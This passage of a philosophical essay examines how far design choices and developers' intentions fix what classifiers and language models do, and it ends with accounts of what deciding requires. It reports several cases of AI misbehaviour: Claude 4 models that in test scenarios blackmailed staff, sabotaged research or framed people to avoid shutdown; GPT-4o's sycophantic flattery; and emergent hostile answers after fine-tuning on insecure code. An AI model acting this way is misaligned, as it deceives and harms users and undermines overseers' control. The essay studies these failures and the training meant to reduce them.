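| Lowest-risk policy | 90 | 197 | 287 |

The lowest-risk policy, Singh and Castillo's own proposal, scores each person with many models and uses the lowest result. Switching to it from RisCanvi would barely change the total number of mistakes, but it would catch 154 more reoffenders and wrongly flag 160 more people who would not have reoffended. A missed reoffender may hurt someone, and a false alarm may keep a person in prison for no good reason, but accuracy counts the two mistakes as equally bad. Records of past prisoners can help estimate how often each mistake will happen, but they cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more reoffender.

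The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson goes further, arguing that values are part of the inference itself. Sterkenburg sets out the argument in *Values in Machine Learning* in order to answer it. Any finite set of examples is consistent with many general rules, so anyone who generalises from them needs some further preference, such as for simpler rules. Johnson thinks that the justification for such a preference, or even its content, can depend on social and political values, even when the preference looks neutral. In one of Johnson's examples, regulators approved a sleeping drug after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism. Assuming that everyone's metabolism was like a man's was simpler, but it led to women taking doses that were too high.

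Sterkenburg replies that the design of learning algorithms also has epistemic reasons behind it, meaning reasons to do with finding out what is true. This seems right for many routine choices. In Enni and Assent's worked example, an imaginary developer penalises large parameters to prevent overfitting, and picks a network that detects patterns in neighbouring pixels because nearby pixels help to show what an object is. A prison official who cares most about public safety and one who cares most about releasing people early should both want to avoid overfitting, since a rule that fits only the quirks of past cases is useless to both.

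Sterkenburg accepts that value judgements inevitably come in when developers put these epistemic principles into practice, and does not conclude that algorithms are free of values. The two philosophers disagree about whether underdetermination by itself proves that values are involved at every point. Sterkenburg also applies "value-laden" to engineers' choices, and doubts that an algorithm makes choices of its own in any clear sense.

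Sterkenburg uses the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between reasons that motivate a choice and reasons that justify it. A politician who owns nursing homes, for example, might vote for more generous care for the elderly to make money, but defend the vote as a way to reduce inequality. A developer who leaves a cut-off at 0.5 may have no motive except convenience, but the cut-off still needs a justification. Asking developers which values guided them will therefore miss many hidden design decisions that they made by default or habit.

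### Equally accurate models that disagree

In *Systemizing Multiplicity*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) divide developers' choices into intentional, conventional and arbitrary ones, and note that most real choices are a mixture. Their standard example of an arbitrary choice is the random seed, a number that determines the sequence a random-number generator produces. Neural networks normally start training with random parameters, so a different seed can lead to a different trained model.

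The new model may be as accurate as the old one but classify some people differently. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Ganesh and colleagues credit the statistician Leo Breiman with introducing the idea to this field in 2001 as the "Rashomon effect", after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. In a paper first circulated in 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues used "underspecification" for the closely related problem that the data and training procedure do not determine a single model.

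Suppose that two models each sort 1,000 people into two categories with 90% accuracy, so each is wrong about 100 people. If they are wrong about the same 100, they agree about everyone. If they share no mistakes, 200 people get the right answer from one model and the wrong answer from the other. Each shared mistake reduces the number of disagreements by two, so 50 shared mistakes would leave 100 disagreements. Overall accuracy therefore limits how much two models can disagree but does not determine how much they do.

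If one of these models refuses someone a loan that the other would have approved, the first model's 90% accuracy does little to justify the refusal. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability". It also reports findings that predictions vary most near the cut-off and that members of minority groups are disproportionately affected.

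Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured the effect of the seed on medical diagnosis. For their main experiment, they trained 1,000 models, 50 for each pairing of five kinds of medical image with four types of neural network. Within a pairing, the models differed only in the seed, which set the starting parameters of the network's last layer. At least two of the 50 models gave different diagnoses for 1.2% of blood-cell images with one type of network, and for 50% of breast ultrasound images with another.

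The second figure counts an image as unstable if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the rest, so it does not mean that the models were evenly split on half the patients. The ultrasound test set also had only 156 images. With one type of network, the accuracy of the ultrasound models varied by up to 16 percentage points, yet the main statistical test could not tell them apart. They counted as "equally accurate" partly because there were too few images to rank them. A test that compared the models image by image was better at finding differences. In one pairing for abdominal CT scans, it distinguished the best model from all but about 12% of the others.

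The seed still changed some diagnoses for no medical reason. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a result that, under certain conditions, two networks trained with different seeds disagree about as often as each is wrong. Two models that are 90% accurate would then disagree on roughly 100 people in 1,000, half the maximum of 200. Some images got the same wrong label from every model, so agreement did not guarantee a correct diagnosis.

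Singh and Castillo found much more agreement between models than in the worst case. They collected 78 models of reoffending that had similar accuracy and similar gaps in error rates between groups. They also proved a lower limit on how often the models in any such collection agree, given their average error. For 78 models that are each wrong 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of Singh and Castillo's basic model, this limit is 54%. Two of their models picked at random agreed on 91% of the people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70%. Although the models gave quite different numbers of points to the same facts, they mostly disagreed about people close to the cut-off.

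These results may not hold elsewhere. Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as never penalising progress in rehabilitation, left less room for disagreement. Earlier studies without those requirements often found more disagreement, including in the COMPAS data. All 78 models were also of one simple type, and a model outside the collection might still reverse the result for someone on whom the 78 agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) examines in theory when models trained on separate samples will agree about most cases. Where people make the final decision, a different score may not change the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) tested this in college admissions.

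### The same model on different computers

Even a finished model with a fixed cut-off can give a person different results on different computers. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) kept the model, the records and the cut-off the same and varied how the computer rounded numbers. They used a small language model to classify 204,204 records about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. With strict 32-bit arithmetic, the model made the same decisions on three graphics processors as in a more precise reference calculation. A setting that rounds more coarsely changed 41 decisions on one processor and 39 on another, and about 22 of the changes were the same on both.

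That is about one decision in 5,000, and the changes affected people whose scores were close to the cut-off. But some widely used software turns this setting on by default on newer processors, so a developer may not know there was a choice.

Compressing a bigger language model to make it cheaper to run produced larger changes. The share of people it classified as employed rose from 45% to 54%, and it passed a fairness check comparing men and women that it had failed before. Zhang and Chu warn against concluding that compression made the model fairer. When they adjusted the cut-off so that the compressed model selected as many people as the original, it failed part of the check again.

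### Whether a random seed reflects a choice

Suppose a lender trains a neural network with a random seed of 1, and the network refuses a woman a loan. An equally accurate network trained with a seed of 2 would have approved her. If a developer typed the 1, her refusal depends on something a person did. But the developer could not have foreseen that this number would lead to her refusal, did not intend it, and would have accepted the other network just as readily. Rehak, who counts even chance among design decisions, could still call the refusal the result of a design decision, but that would not explain why she was refused and a similar applicant was not.

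A better argument is that the relevant choice was to let a single model settle cases on which equally good models disagree. Ganesh and colleagues similarly describe multiplicity as arbitrariness in which model the developer selects. Lockfisch and colleagues tested an alternative in which a group of models gives a diagnosis only when every member agrees, and a doctor handles the remaining cases. The groups' diagnoses were more accurate and usually more consistent, but more patients had to wait for a person to look at their scans.

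Singh and Castillo's lowest-risk policy settles disagreements between models in the prisoner's favour, following the legal principle that doubt should benefit the accused. They argue that when a decision can punish someone, the institution should bear the consequences of the models' disagreement. However, the policy misses some reoffenders whom other methods would catch. It also performed well partly because most people do not reoffend, so it might do worse where the predicted outcome is common.

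The argument shows that developers are responsible for leaving close cases to chance, but not that they chose each result, any more than they choose a language model's random draws. A council that gives out school places by lottery also leaves the result to chance, but its lottery is easier to defend than the lender's network because parents know about it and a child who loses this year might win next year. The lender's draw happened once, during training, so the woman will be refused again if she reapplies with the same details.

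If many lenders use the same network, she will get that refusal from all of them. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whom Lockfisch and colleagues cite, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is wrong in itself only if the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. Patients arguably have such a right. It is less clear that loan applicants do, but their case is stronger when they have no other lender to try.

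What the developer could have done also matters. Training 50 small image classifiers is affordable, but training even a second copy of a very large model may not be. A developer with only one model cannot tell which applicants would have got a different answer from another model. But they can expect that some would have, and that most of those applicants have scores near the cut-off. A person could review applications near the cut-off before the lender refuses them.

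## How far do developers' intentions fix what a language model does?

A lender that dislikes its model's refusals can move the cut-off and count how many decisions change, but the developers of a language model have no such setting for honesty or tact. They shape its behaviour through several rounds of training and through written instructions. Each time, they supply text or scores and rely on the model to apply the lesson to situations that nobody wrote down, which researchers call generalisation.

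### Where developers can intervene

Training begins with a huge collection of text, from which the model learns to predict the next token. Developers choose which text to collect, which languages to favour and what to filter out, but they cannot choose what the model picks up from each document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) suspect that the company's model, Claude, learned what to expect of an AI largely from science fiction, in which AIs often behave badly. This first stage produces a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Given a question about a loan application, it might add three more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper.

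Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company starts with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Developers choose these examples, but even a large set covers only a tiny share of what users will ask.

Developers next train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. OpenAI's signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response. Developers choose the signals and how much each one counts, but not what the model will do to score well.

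Both companies also publish a document about how their models should behave, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. Such a document affects a model's parameters only once developers use it in training, for example by rewarding responses that comply with it. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) concedes that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of conversations. The company therefore tries to cultivate good judgement, deliberately leaving much to how the model generalises.

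Finally, whoever deploys the model can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, in front of every conversation. A system prompt changes no parameters and takes effect at once, but the model still has to apply it. In a fictional scenario that Anthropic used as a test, models had the goal of serving American interests and learned that they were about to be shut down. Some reasoned that they could not serve American interests once shut down, and blackmailed the employee responsible, although their goal did not mention blackmail.

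### Do models share their makers' politics?

If developers' own views get into a model by any of these routes, models from different companies should differ in ways that match the companies. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences in 19 models from eight countries. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. In a new conversation, the same model then read each description and rated what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers chose this method over political questionnaires because models answer questionnaires inconsistently and ordinary users rarely ask such questions.

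Buyl and colleagues labelled the figures with 61 tags, such as support for the European Union, and converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1. If a model's descriptions of three pro-EU politicians were rated neutral, positive and very positive, its score for that tag would be (0.5 + 0.75 + 1)/3 = 0.75. A single axis from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7% of the variation in these scores.

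The biggest gaps were mostly as expected. American models writing in English assessed Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably, while Chinese models writing in Chinese did the same for Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. But this comparison changes the language as well as the country, and language has its own effect, since the same model gave different assessments in different languages. In a study of 300,000 real conversations, Anthropic found that the values Claude expresses also vary with language, although the company has one constitution for all languages.

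Comparing models from one country in one language is fairer. Among American models writing in English, Google's Gemini was more favourable to figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, and xAI's Grok to figures associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's closer to Gemini. Buyl and colleagues measured the models' assessments but not their creators' views, so it is unknown whether the companies' staff differ in the same way. The title of their study therefore claims more than they tested. They say they did not try to identify causes, because most companies publish too little about how they design their models.

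Teuken, a German model, is a better case because its makers said they wanted it to reflect European values better than models centred on English do. Its French and Spanish answers were clear outliers at the progressive end. That fits the stated aim, but Teuken is one small model, and the choice of training text could have had the same effect without any such aim. Buyl and colleagues reasonably count the selection of text as a design choice, but a company can select text because it is cheap and plentiful.

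### Tracing a leaning to a training stage

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) could look for causes because they trained the models themselves. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly gave different answers. They reworded each training question in 25 ways and built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples giving one group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They then trained three base models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on these sets.

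To measure the result, they counted the questions on which a model gave each group's majority answer and calculated

agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

An agreement score of 0.5 means the model matches each group equally often. Suppose 70% of the training examples give the Democratic answer, and the trained model matches Democrats on 88 questions and Republicans on 12. Its agreement score is 0.88, which is 0.18 further from an even split than the 0.70 in the training examples. Liu and colleagues call this amplification, and they found it in every model and for every pair of groups when the models answered directly.

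The amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities, so it was not only a result of rounding, in which a model that gives "agree" a probability of 0.7 says "agree" every time because it always writes its most probable answer. The amplification mostly disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, although they still leaned towards whichever group had more examples. A weaker leaning also appeared on questions that the training sets did not cover. So a developer who gathers opinions without checking their balance may get a model that is more one-sided than the data and also leans on topics the data don't cover.

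The training method mattered more than the model or the pair of groups. Besides supervised fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues used two methods that compare answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from pairs of answers and makes the chosen one more probable than the rejected one. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the average. If three of four answers earn 1 and the last earns 0, the average is 0.75, so the training favours the three and discourages the last. If all four answers are the same, they earn the same reward, and the training favours none of them.

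The order of DPO and GRPO matters. Fine-tuning followed by DPO and then GRPO gave the weakest amplification, while amplification stayed strong when GRPO came before DPO. This may be because DPO makes a model very confident, so its answers vary little and a later round of GRPO changes little. An engineer could easily choose the order for technical reasons without suspecting that it affects how far a model leans towards one party. That would be a hidden design decision like those that multiverse analysis revealed in classifiers.

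The training method also affects how easily a developer can undo a leaning. In one of the three models, a second round of fine-tuning returned every version to an even split, however lopsided it had been, when each side had 40% to 60% of the new examples. DPO on balanced examples left most of the old preference in place, and the most one-sided versions needed a clear majority of examples from the opposing party to become balanced. Some sequences of methods that included GRPO could not restore balance with any mixture of examples. In experiments with two families of models, *Value Drifts* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning generally set a model's values and that later preference training rarely changed them. One possible reason is that popular preference datasets contain few pairs of answers that differ in values.

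A model can pick up a political leaning that its developers don't see in their data. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on the output of their one-sided models, and the smaller models took on the same preferences, although the training text contained no explicit opinion questions. Companies often train small models on the output of larger ones from elsewhere, so a model's politics may depend on choices that another company made, perhaps without noticing.

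The experiments establish cause and effect better than Buyl and colleagues' comparison does, but they are less like ordinary use. They use multiple-choice survey questions, which Buyl and colleagues had good reason to avoid, and small models that did not go through anything like a commercial developer's full post-training.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it published a longer account of what had changed in training.

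The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considers the signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

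In a made-up example, a user plans to leave a steady job to sell umbrellas for dogs, and the model drafts two replies.

| | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Reward at 90% and 10% | Reward at 60% and 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Training favours the frank reply when the primary signal counts for 90% of the reward, and the flattering reply when it counts for 60%. Both signals rate the two replies the same way in each case, so changing the weights changes the result even if nobody wants flattery.

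OpenAI calls this an early assessment and says only that each change "may have played a part". It reports no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs signal is a plausible cause, but its share in the result is unknown. The company had looked at the changes individually, and each had seemed beneficial. Checking each change individually is a weak test if the problem comes from their combination, as much of the unfairness in Simson and colleagues' classifiers did.

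OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no test before the update's launch measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April, the company saw that the model was not behaving as it wanted. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

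The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the update went against the developer's written intention. The document could not prevent this because the training followed the reward signals, which had come to favour different behaviour.

### Insecure code and hostile answers

OpenAI's reward signal was at least related to the behaviour that went wrong, since it recorded how much users liked their answers. In a case known as emergent misalignment, the training data seemed unrelated to the result. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models on answers containing code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic replies to general questions that had nothing to do with programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

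Two controls narrow down the cause. Training on secure code did not produce hostile answers, so fine-tuning on code is not enough by itself. Training on insecure code that the data presented as educational did not produce them either. The models still learned to write flawed code, but the context gave an innocent reason for it. The hostile answers seem to depend on whether the examples look like the work of someone who would slip a security flaw into another person's program.

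One explanation starts with the text that models first learn from. Anthropic argues, in presenting its "persona selection model", that AI assistants appear to behave in human-like ways by default, without developers having to instil this. If a base model has learned to imitate many sorts of people, fine-tuning it on unexplained sabotage may make it imitate the sort of people who would commit sabotage, including their other behaviour. This is a hypothesis, but unlike the simpler idea that bad code produces bad behaviour, it fits the educational control.

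Betley and colleagues chose the insecure code deliberately, but they did not write the model's hostile answers or include anything like them in the training data. A company could train a model on insecure code by accident if it used a large body of carelessly written programs, though we can't tell from the controls how a model trained on a mixture of careless and careful code would behave.

### Training on examples, training on reasons

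If a narrow bad habit can spread, a narrow good one might too, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have studied whether it does. Anthropic wanted to fix a problem with its Claude 4 models, which in fictional test scenarios sometimes blackmailed staff to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed people for crimes. Kutasov and colleagues considered whether the company's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour. They concluded that it arose mainly because almost all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the tests the model used tools such as email without supervision. In situations its safety training did not cover, Claude seems to have reverted to what it had learned from the text it was first trained on.

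Claude can behave worse with an email account than in a chat without anyone having decided that it should. The training had been good enough when people mainly talked to the models, but then the models' uses changed. When Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the same chats, test scores improved faster, even though the tools were no use for the tasks.

They then tried to remove the behaviour from Claude Sonnet 4 with different sets of examples. The rates below are averages over the tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing.

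| Additional training | Size in tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Model declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Same kind of dilemmas, with fuller ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| Larger set of dilemmas with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Model advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The rate in the second row fell by only a third, which is surprising because every example showed an AI declining to do almost exactly what the tests tempted it to do. To get better examples, Kutasov and colleagues gave a model extra instructions, such as to be open and respect established rules, when it wrote its responses, then deleted the instructions before training. In the new responses, the model discussed why the tempting action was wrong instead of merely avoiding it.

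The advice examples in the last row are much less like the tests. In a typical example, a person asks how to settle a copyright dispute, and the model gives careful advice in keeping with the constitution. The model has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own. Training on these examples worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text about dilemmas like those in the tests. The resulting model also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour.

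Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons behind good behaviour works better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, but giving reasons may not be enough. In the last step of producing the advice examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training, even though the unrevised responses also came from a model instructed to follow the constitution and presumably gave some reasons. The quality of the reasons, or how closely they match the constitution, seems to matter a great deal, but nobody has yet separated the effects of the two.

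Training a model directly on the tested situations also makes the test less informative, because the model can score well and still misbehave in other situations. Anthropic trained two of its released models this way, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods.

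Developers can also use the constitution earlier in training, by training the model on documents about it. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on invented documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, few of them about anything like blackmail. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind survived later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolated the effect of such documents by teaching two models different specifications and then fine-tuning them identically. The models could still adopt different values. The fine-tuning examples were compatible with more than one set of values, and the documents affected which set each model learned. A developer that publishes only its fine-tuning examples therefore leaves out part of what shaped the model.

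Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, mostly mid-sized and small ones, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why the methods work. Some results also suggest that the models had not fully internalized the training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when a test gave the AI a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

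Seven months later, a colleague was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, which studies what happens inside Anthropic's models, has moved towards finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, partly because of cases such as an attack on a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The two assessments are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that generalise unusually well, and their first attempts gave the weak results that Lindsey describes as common. But Lindsey's assessment is the better guide to what to expect from a method that nobody has tested outside the cases it was designed for.

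### Choices without intentions

In the retraining experiments, changing the data or the method changed the model's behaviour. This is good evidence that language models' behaviour depends on design choices, but much weaker evidence that the developers intended the results. In the most striking cases, they plainly did not. OpenAI had advised against sycophancy in writing, although Samuel might have called it a "subsidiary intention" of the company's.

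A company's published principles may be poor evidence of what it wants. If it says it values candour but rewards its model for pleasing people, the weights on its reward signals may be better evidence of its priorities. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, despite some embarrassment, and a company that wanted a flattering model would be unlikely to do that. If OpenAI had left the update in place after that Sunday, the flattery would have become its choice.

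Launching the model was itself a choice. OpenAI's staff knew that sycophancy was a risk, had no test for it, and overruled the testers who noticed something odd. Although they did not foresee how the model would behave, they could tell that they might be missing something. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* now says that nobody can test a model in every situation it might meet, and that how well test results carry over to unfamiliar situations is a central research question. Developers who accept this cannot treat each new failure as completely unexpected, even when they could not have predicted that particular one.

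It is also getting harder to tell whose choices a model's behaviour depends on. The thumbs signal came from millions of users, none of whom meant to make the chatbot sycophantic. A small model's leanings may come from another company's larger model. In Anthropic's advice examples, a step in which Claude rewrote its own answers cut misbehaviour from 19% to about 1%. People at Anthropic chose the constitution and the procedure, but Claude wrote the answers that changed the next model's behaviour.

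## What must a system do to count as deciding?

Whether a model decides depends on what deciding requires, and the main philosophical accounts imply different answers for the same machines. Claude's part in writing those training answers does not show that it decided anything, and the influence of Anthropic's staff does not rule it out, since children make decisions despite their parents' influence.

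Three systems are useful for comparing them: the credit model and its cut-off from the first section, Samuel's checkers program, and a language-model agent. Such an agent is a language model that software runs repeatedly so that it can use tools and respond to the results. Suppose a woman asks one to book a train to Edinburgh that arrives before noon and costs less than £80. The agent searches a timetable and finds a £45 train that arrives at 1.10 pm and a £62 train that arrives at 11.40 am. It writes a short comparison and books the £62 train.

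### Selecting and weighing

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguishes a narrow sense of "making a decision" from a broad one. In the narrow sense, a decision is only the selection of a course of action, so someone who picks a card during a card trick has made one, however they picked it. In the broad sense, a decision also includes the process that leads to the selection, such as looking for options and weighing their advantages.

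Moor expected critics to say that computers make decisions only in the narrow sense, much as a tossed coin does. His counterexample was Samuel's checkers program, which finds and weighs its options before it selects a move. The program evaluates positions with a weighted sum, but Moor did not think this mattered, because a person could choose moves with the same sum, though far more slowly.

| Step | Credit model and cut-off | Checkers program | Booking agent |
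|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the options | The lender fixed two in advance | Works out the legal moves | Searches a timetable |
| Weighing them | Scores the applicant, not the options | Scores positions several moves ahead | Compares prices and arrival times in writing |
| Selecting one | Compares the score with the cut-off | Plays the move with the best score | Outputs a booking command |

The credit model decides in the narrow sense but fits the broad one poorly, because it never compares approval with refusal. The lender made that comparison beforehand, when it worked out a cut-off of 1/6 from its costs. A slightly different program could make the comparison itself. For the applicant with a 0.20 probability of default, it would calculate an expected loss of 200 from approval and nothing from refusal, and refuse. The two programs would give every applicant the same answer, but only the second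 would compare the options, so nobody can tell from a system's outputs alone whether it decides in the broad sense. The booking agent appears to decide in that sense, provided that its written comparison influences what it books.

Some people object that deciding has to be conscious. Moor replies that people often choose food or clothes with no awareness of why, and that drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. These examples show that a particular decision can be unconscious, but not that something that is never conscious could decide, because everyone in them is conscious at other times and the driver could start paying attention to the road.

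Another objection is that people merely use computers to make decisions. Moor thinks this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide, which comes from having the right position and authority. Many people could make a US president's decisions, but only the president has the power to, because the voters granted it. The voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Similarly, if a bank tests a credit model on old applications for a year and then connects it to the loan system, the model gains power over applicants without any change in its ability.

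Moor does not defend every claim that a computer decided something. He imagines a company spokesman announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority.

### Calculation and judgement

Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a summary of his 1976 book of the same name, he regarded deciding as a computational activity that people can program, and choosing as the product of judgement, which can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotions. *The Limits of Computation* relates the book to the idea that human thought cannot be reduced to logical functions. By Weizenbaum's distinction, all three systems can decide, even the credit model, but none of them chooses.

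Weizenbaum concluded that nobody should give computers the work of a judge or a psychiatrist. In a passage that Moor quotes, he grants that they might sometimes reach "correct" decisions, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He considered computers outsiders to human affairs. Moor answers that an outsider may lack information but need not lack competence. A computer may be good at making decisions about bacterial infections even though it never has one. His example was MYCIN, a program that used more than 200 rules to recommend antibiotics and could explain how it reached its conclusions. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

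MYCIN's record is evidence of competence, but it does not fully answer Weizenbaum's objection. A defendant might object to being sentenced by a program, even one that always passed the same sentences as a good judge, because nobody who understands what prison is like would have considered the case. In Moor's terms, this is a reason not to give the program the power to decide, but it does not show that the program lacks the ability to do so.

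The distinction between deciding and choosing also has a problem. If choosing is defined as something other than calculation, no computer could choose, whatever we found by examining it. If the distinction is instead a claim about how human thought works, it might be false. Moor points out, in reply to another critic, that what doesn't seem to follow laws at one level may follow them at another. The processes behind a judge's intuitions could be computable even though the judge isn't aware of computing anything.

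### Forming an intention

In a widely adopted account in the philosophy of action, Alfred Mele defines deciding to do something as forming an intention to do it in a single momentary mental act. Deliberation may precede the decision but is not part of it. Mele distinguishes forming an intention from passively acquiring one. A man who cycles to work every day may set off intending to cycle without having decided to. If he sees dark clouds, wonders whether to take the bus, and makes up his mind to take it, he has decided.

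This account is hard to apply to the two simpler systems. The credit model produces its output and stops, so there is nothing for an intention to guide. The checkers program plays its best-scoring move at once and starts a new search on its next turn, so it has no plan to keep to. Saying that it forms an intention and immediately acts on it, as people sometimes do, would add nothing to saying that it selects a move.

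*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats a definition of intention as "choice with commitment" and, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, lists the roles intentions play. An agent must work out how to carry out an intention, so after picking a train, the booking agent has to find a way to pay. An intention also rules out others that conflict with it, so the agent should not accept a meeting in London at 11 am on the woman's behalf. The agent should keep track of whether it has succeeded, but it need not intend every side effect it expects, such as a lower balance in her bank account.

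A developer could test these jobs without knowing what the agent experiences, if anything, for example by making the first payment fail. If the agent tries again to pay for the same train, its earlier choice is still guiding it. If it starts planning the trip from scratch, it may have selected a train without ever intending to take that particular one.

There is some evidence that language-model agents reach a point at which they settle what to do. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) tracked how strongly agents favoured each action as they reasoned their way around simple grid worlds described in text. The agents' preferences sharpened around a "commitment point", and they reported less uncertainty near it. This resembles the moment of decision in Mele's account. However, changes in the agents' individual beliefs did not consistently explain changes in which action they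 favoured, whereas we usually expect people to make up their minds because of something they believe.

A sharp change in preference could also be something that happens to an agent rather than something it does. Philosophers have the same difficulty with people. Some hold that forming an intention is an intentional act only if the person already had another intention, such as to make up their mind. Mele disagrees. Until philosophers agree on what makes deciding an act in a person, it will be hard to say what to look for in a machine.

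### Predicting a system from its aims

Someone who takes what Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance predicts what a thing will do by treating it as having beliefs and aims and acting rationally on them. This approach does not require finding a momentary act inside the system. Someone who assumes that Samuel's program wants to win can predict, without knowing any of its weights, that it will not give away pieces for nothing. Dennett thinks such descriptions are true when they capture a real pattern that allows prediction. Dennett counts anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way as an intentional system by definition, as List (2025) notes in *Can AI systems have free will?*.

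The approach can seem too generous, because it implies that a thermostat "chooses" to turn on the heating when it "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees and "believes" it is colder. List therefore proposes a stricter rule: we should attribute choice to a system only if seeing it as an agent explains its behaviour clearly better than not doing so. The thermostat fails because a simpler, mechanical explanation is available. The credit model also fails, because saying that it wants to avoid defaults and believes this applicant is risky adds nothing to the explanation that the formula and the cut-off already provide.

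List also disagrees with Dennett about what a good explanation shows. List thinks it is evidence that a system is an agent but does not make the system an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but does not give them the ability.

List rejects a chess computer along with the thermostat, which suggests that Samuel's program would fail too, although Moor considered it a paradigm of decision making. The verdict on Samuel's program is less secure, because List allows that a system may be so complex that people cannot in practice explain it without referring to beliefs and aims. The program went through far too many moves each turn for a person to check by hand during a game, so its opponent has to think about what it is trying to do, while its programmer can consult the code and may not need to. Whether an explanation in terms of agency is "clearly better" seems to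 depend partly on who needs the explanation and what they have to work with.

For language models, part of the question is empirical. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs. Beliefs inferred from a model's behaviour generally predicted its outputs better when the model was more capable. Dennett's account requires this kind of pattern, which is also evidence against the idea that people attribute beliefs to chatbots only out of habit.

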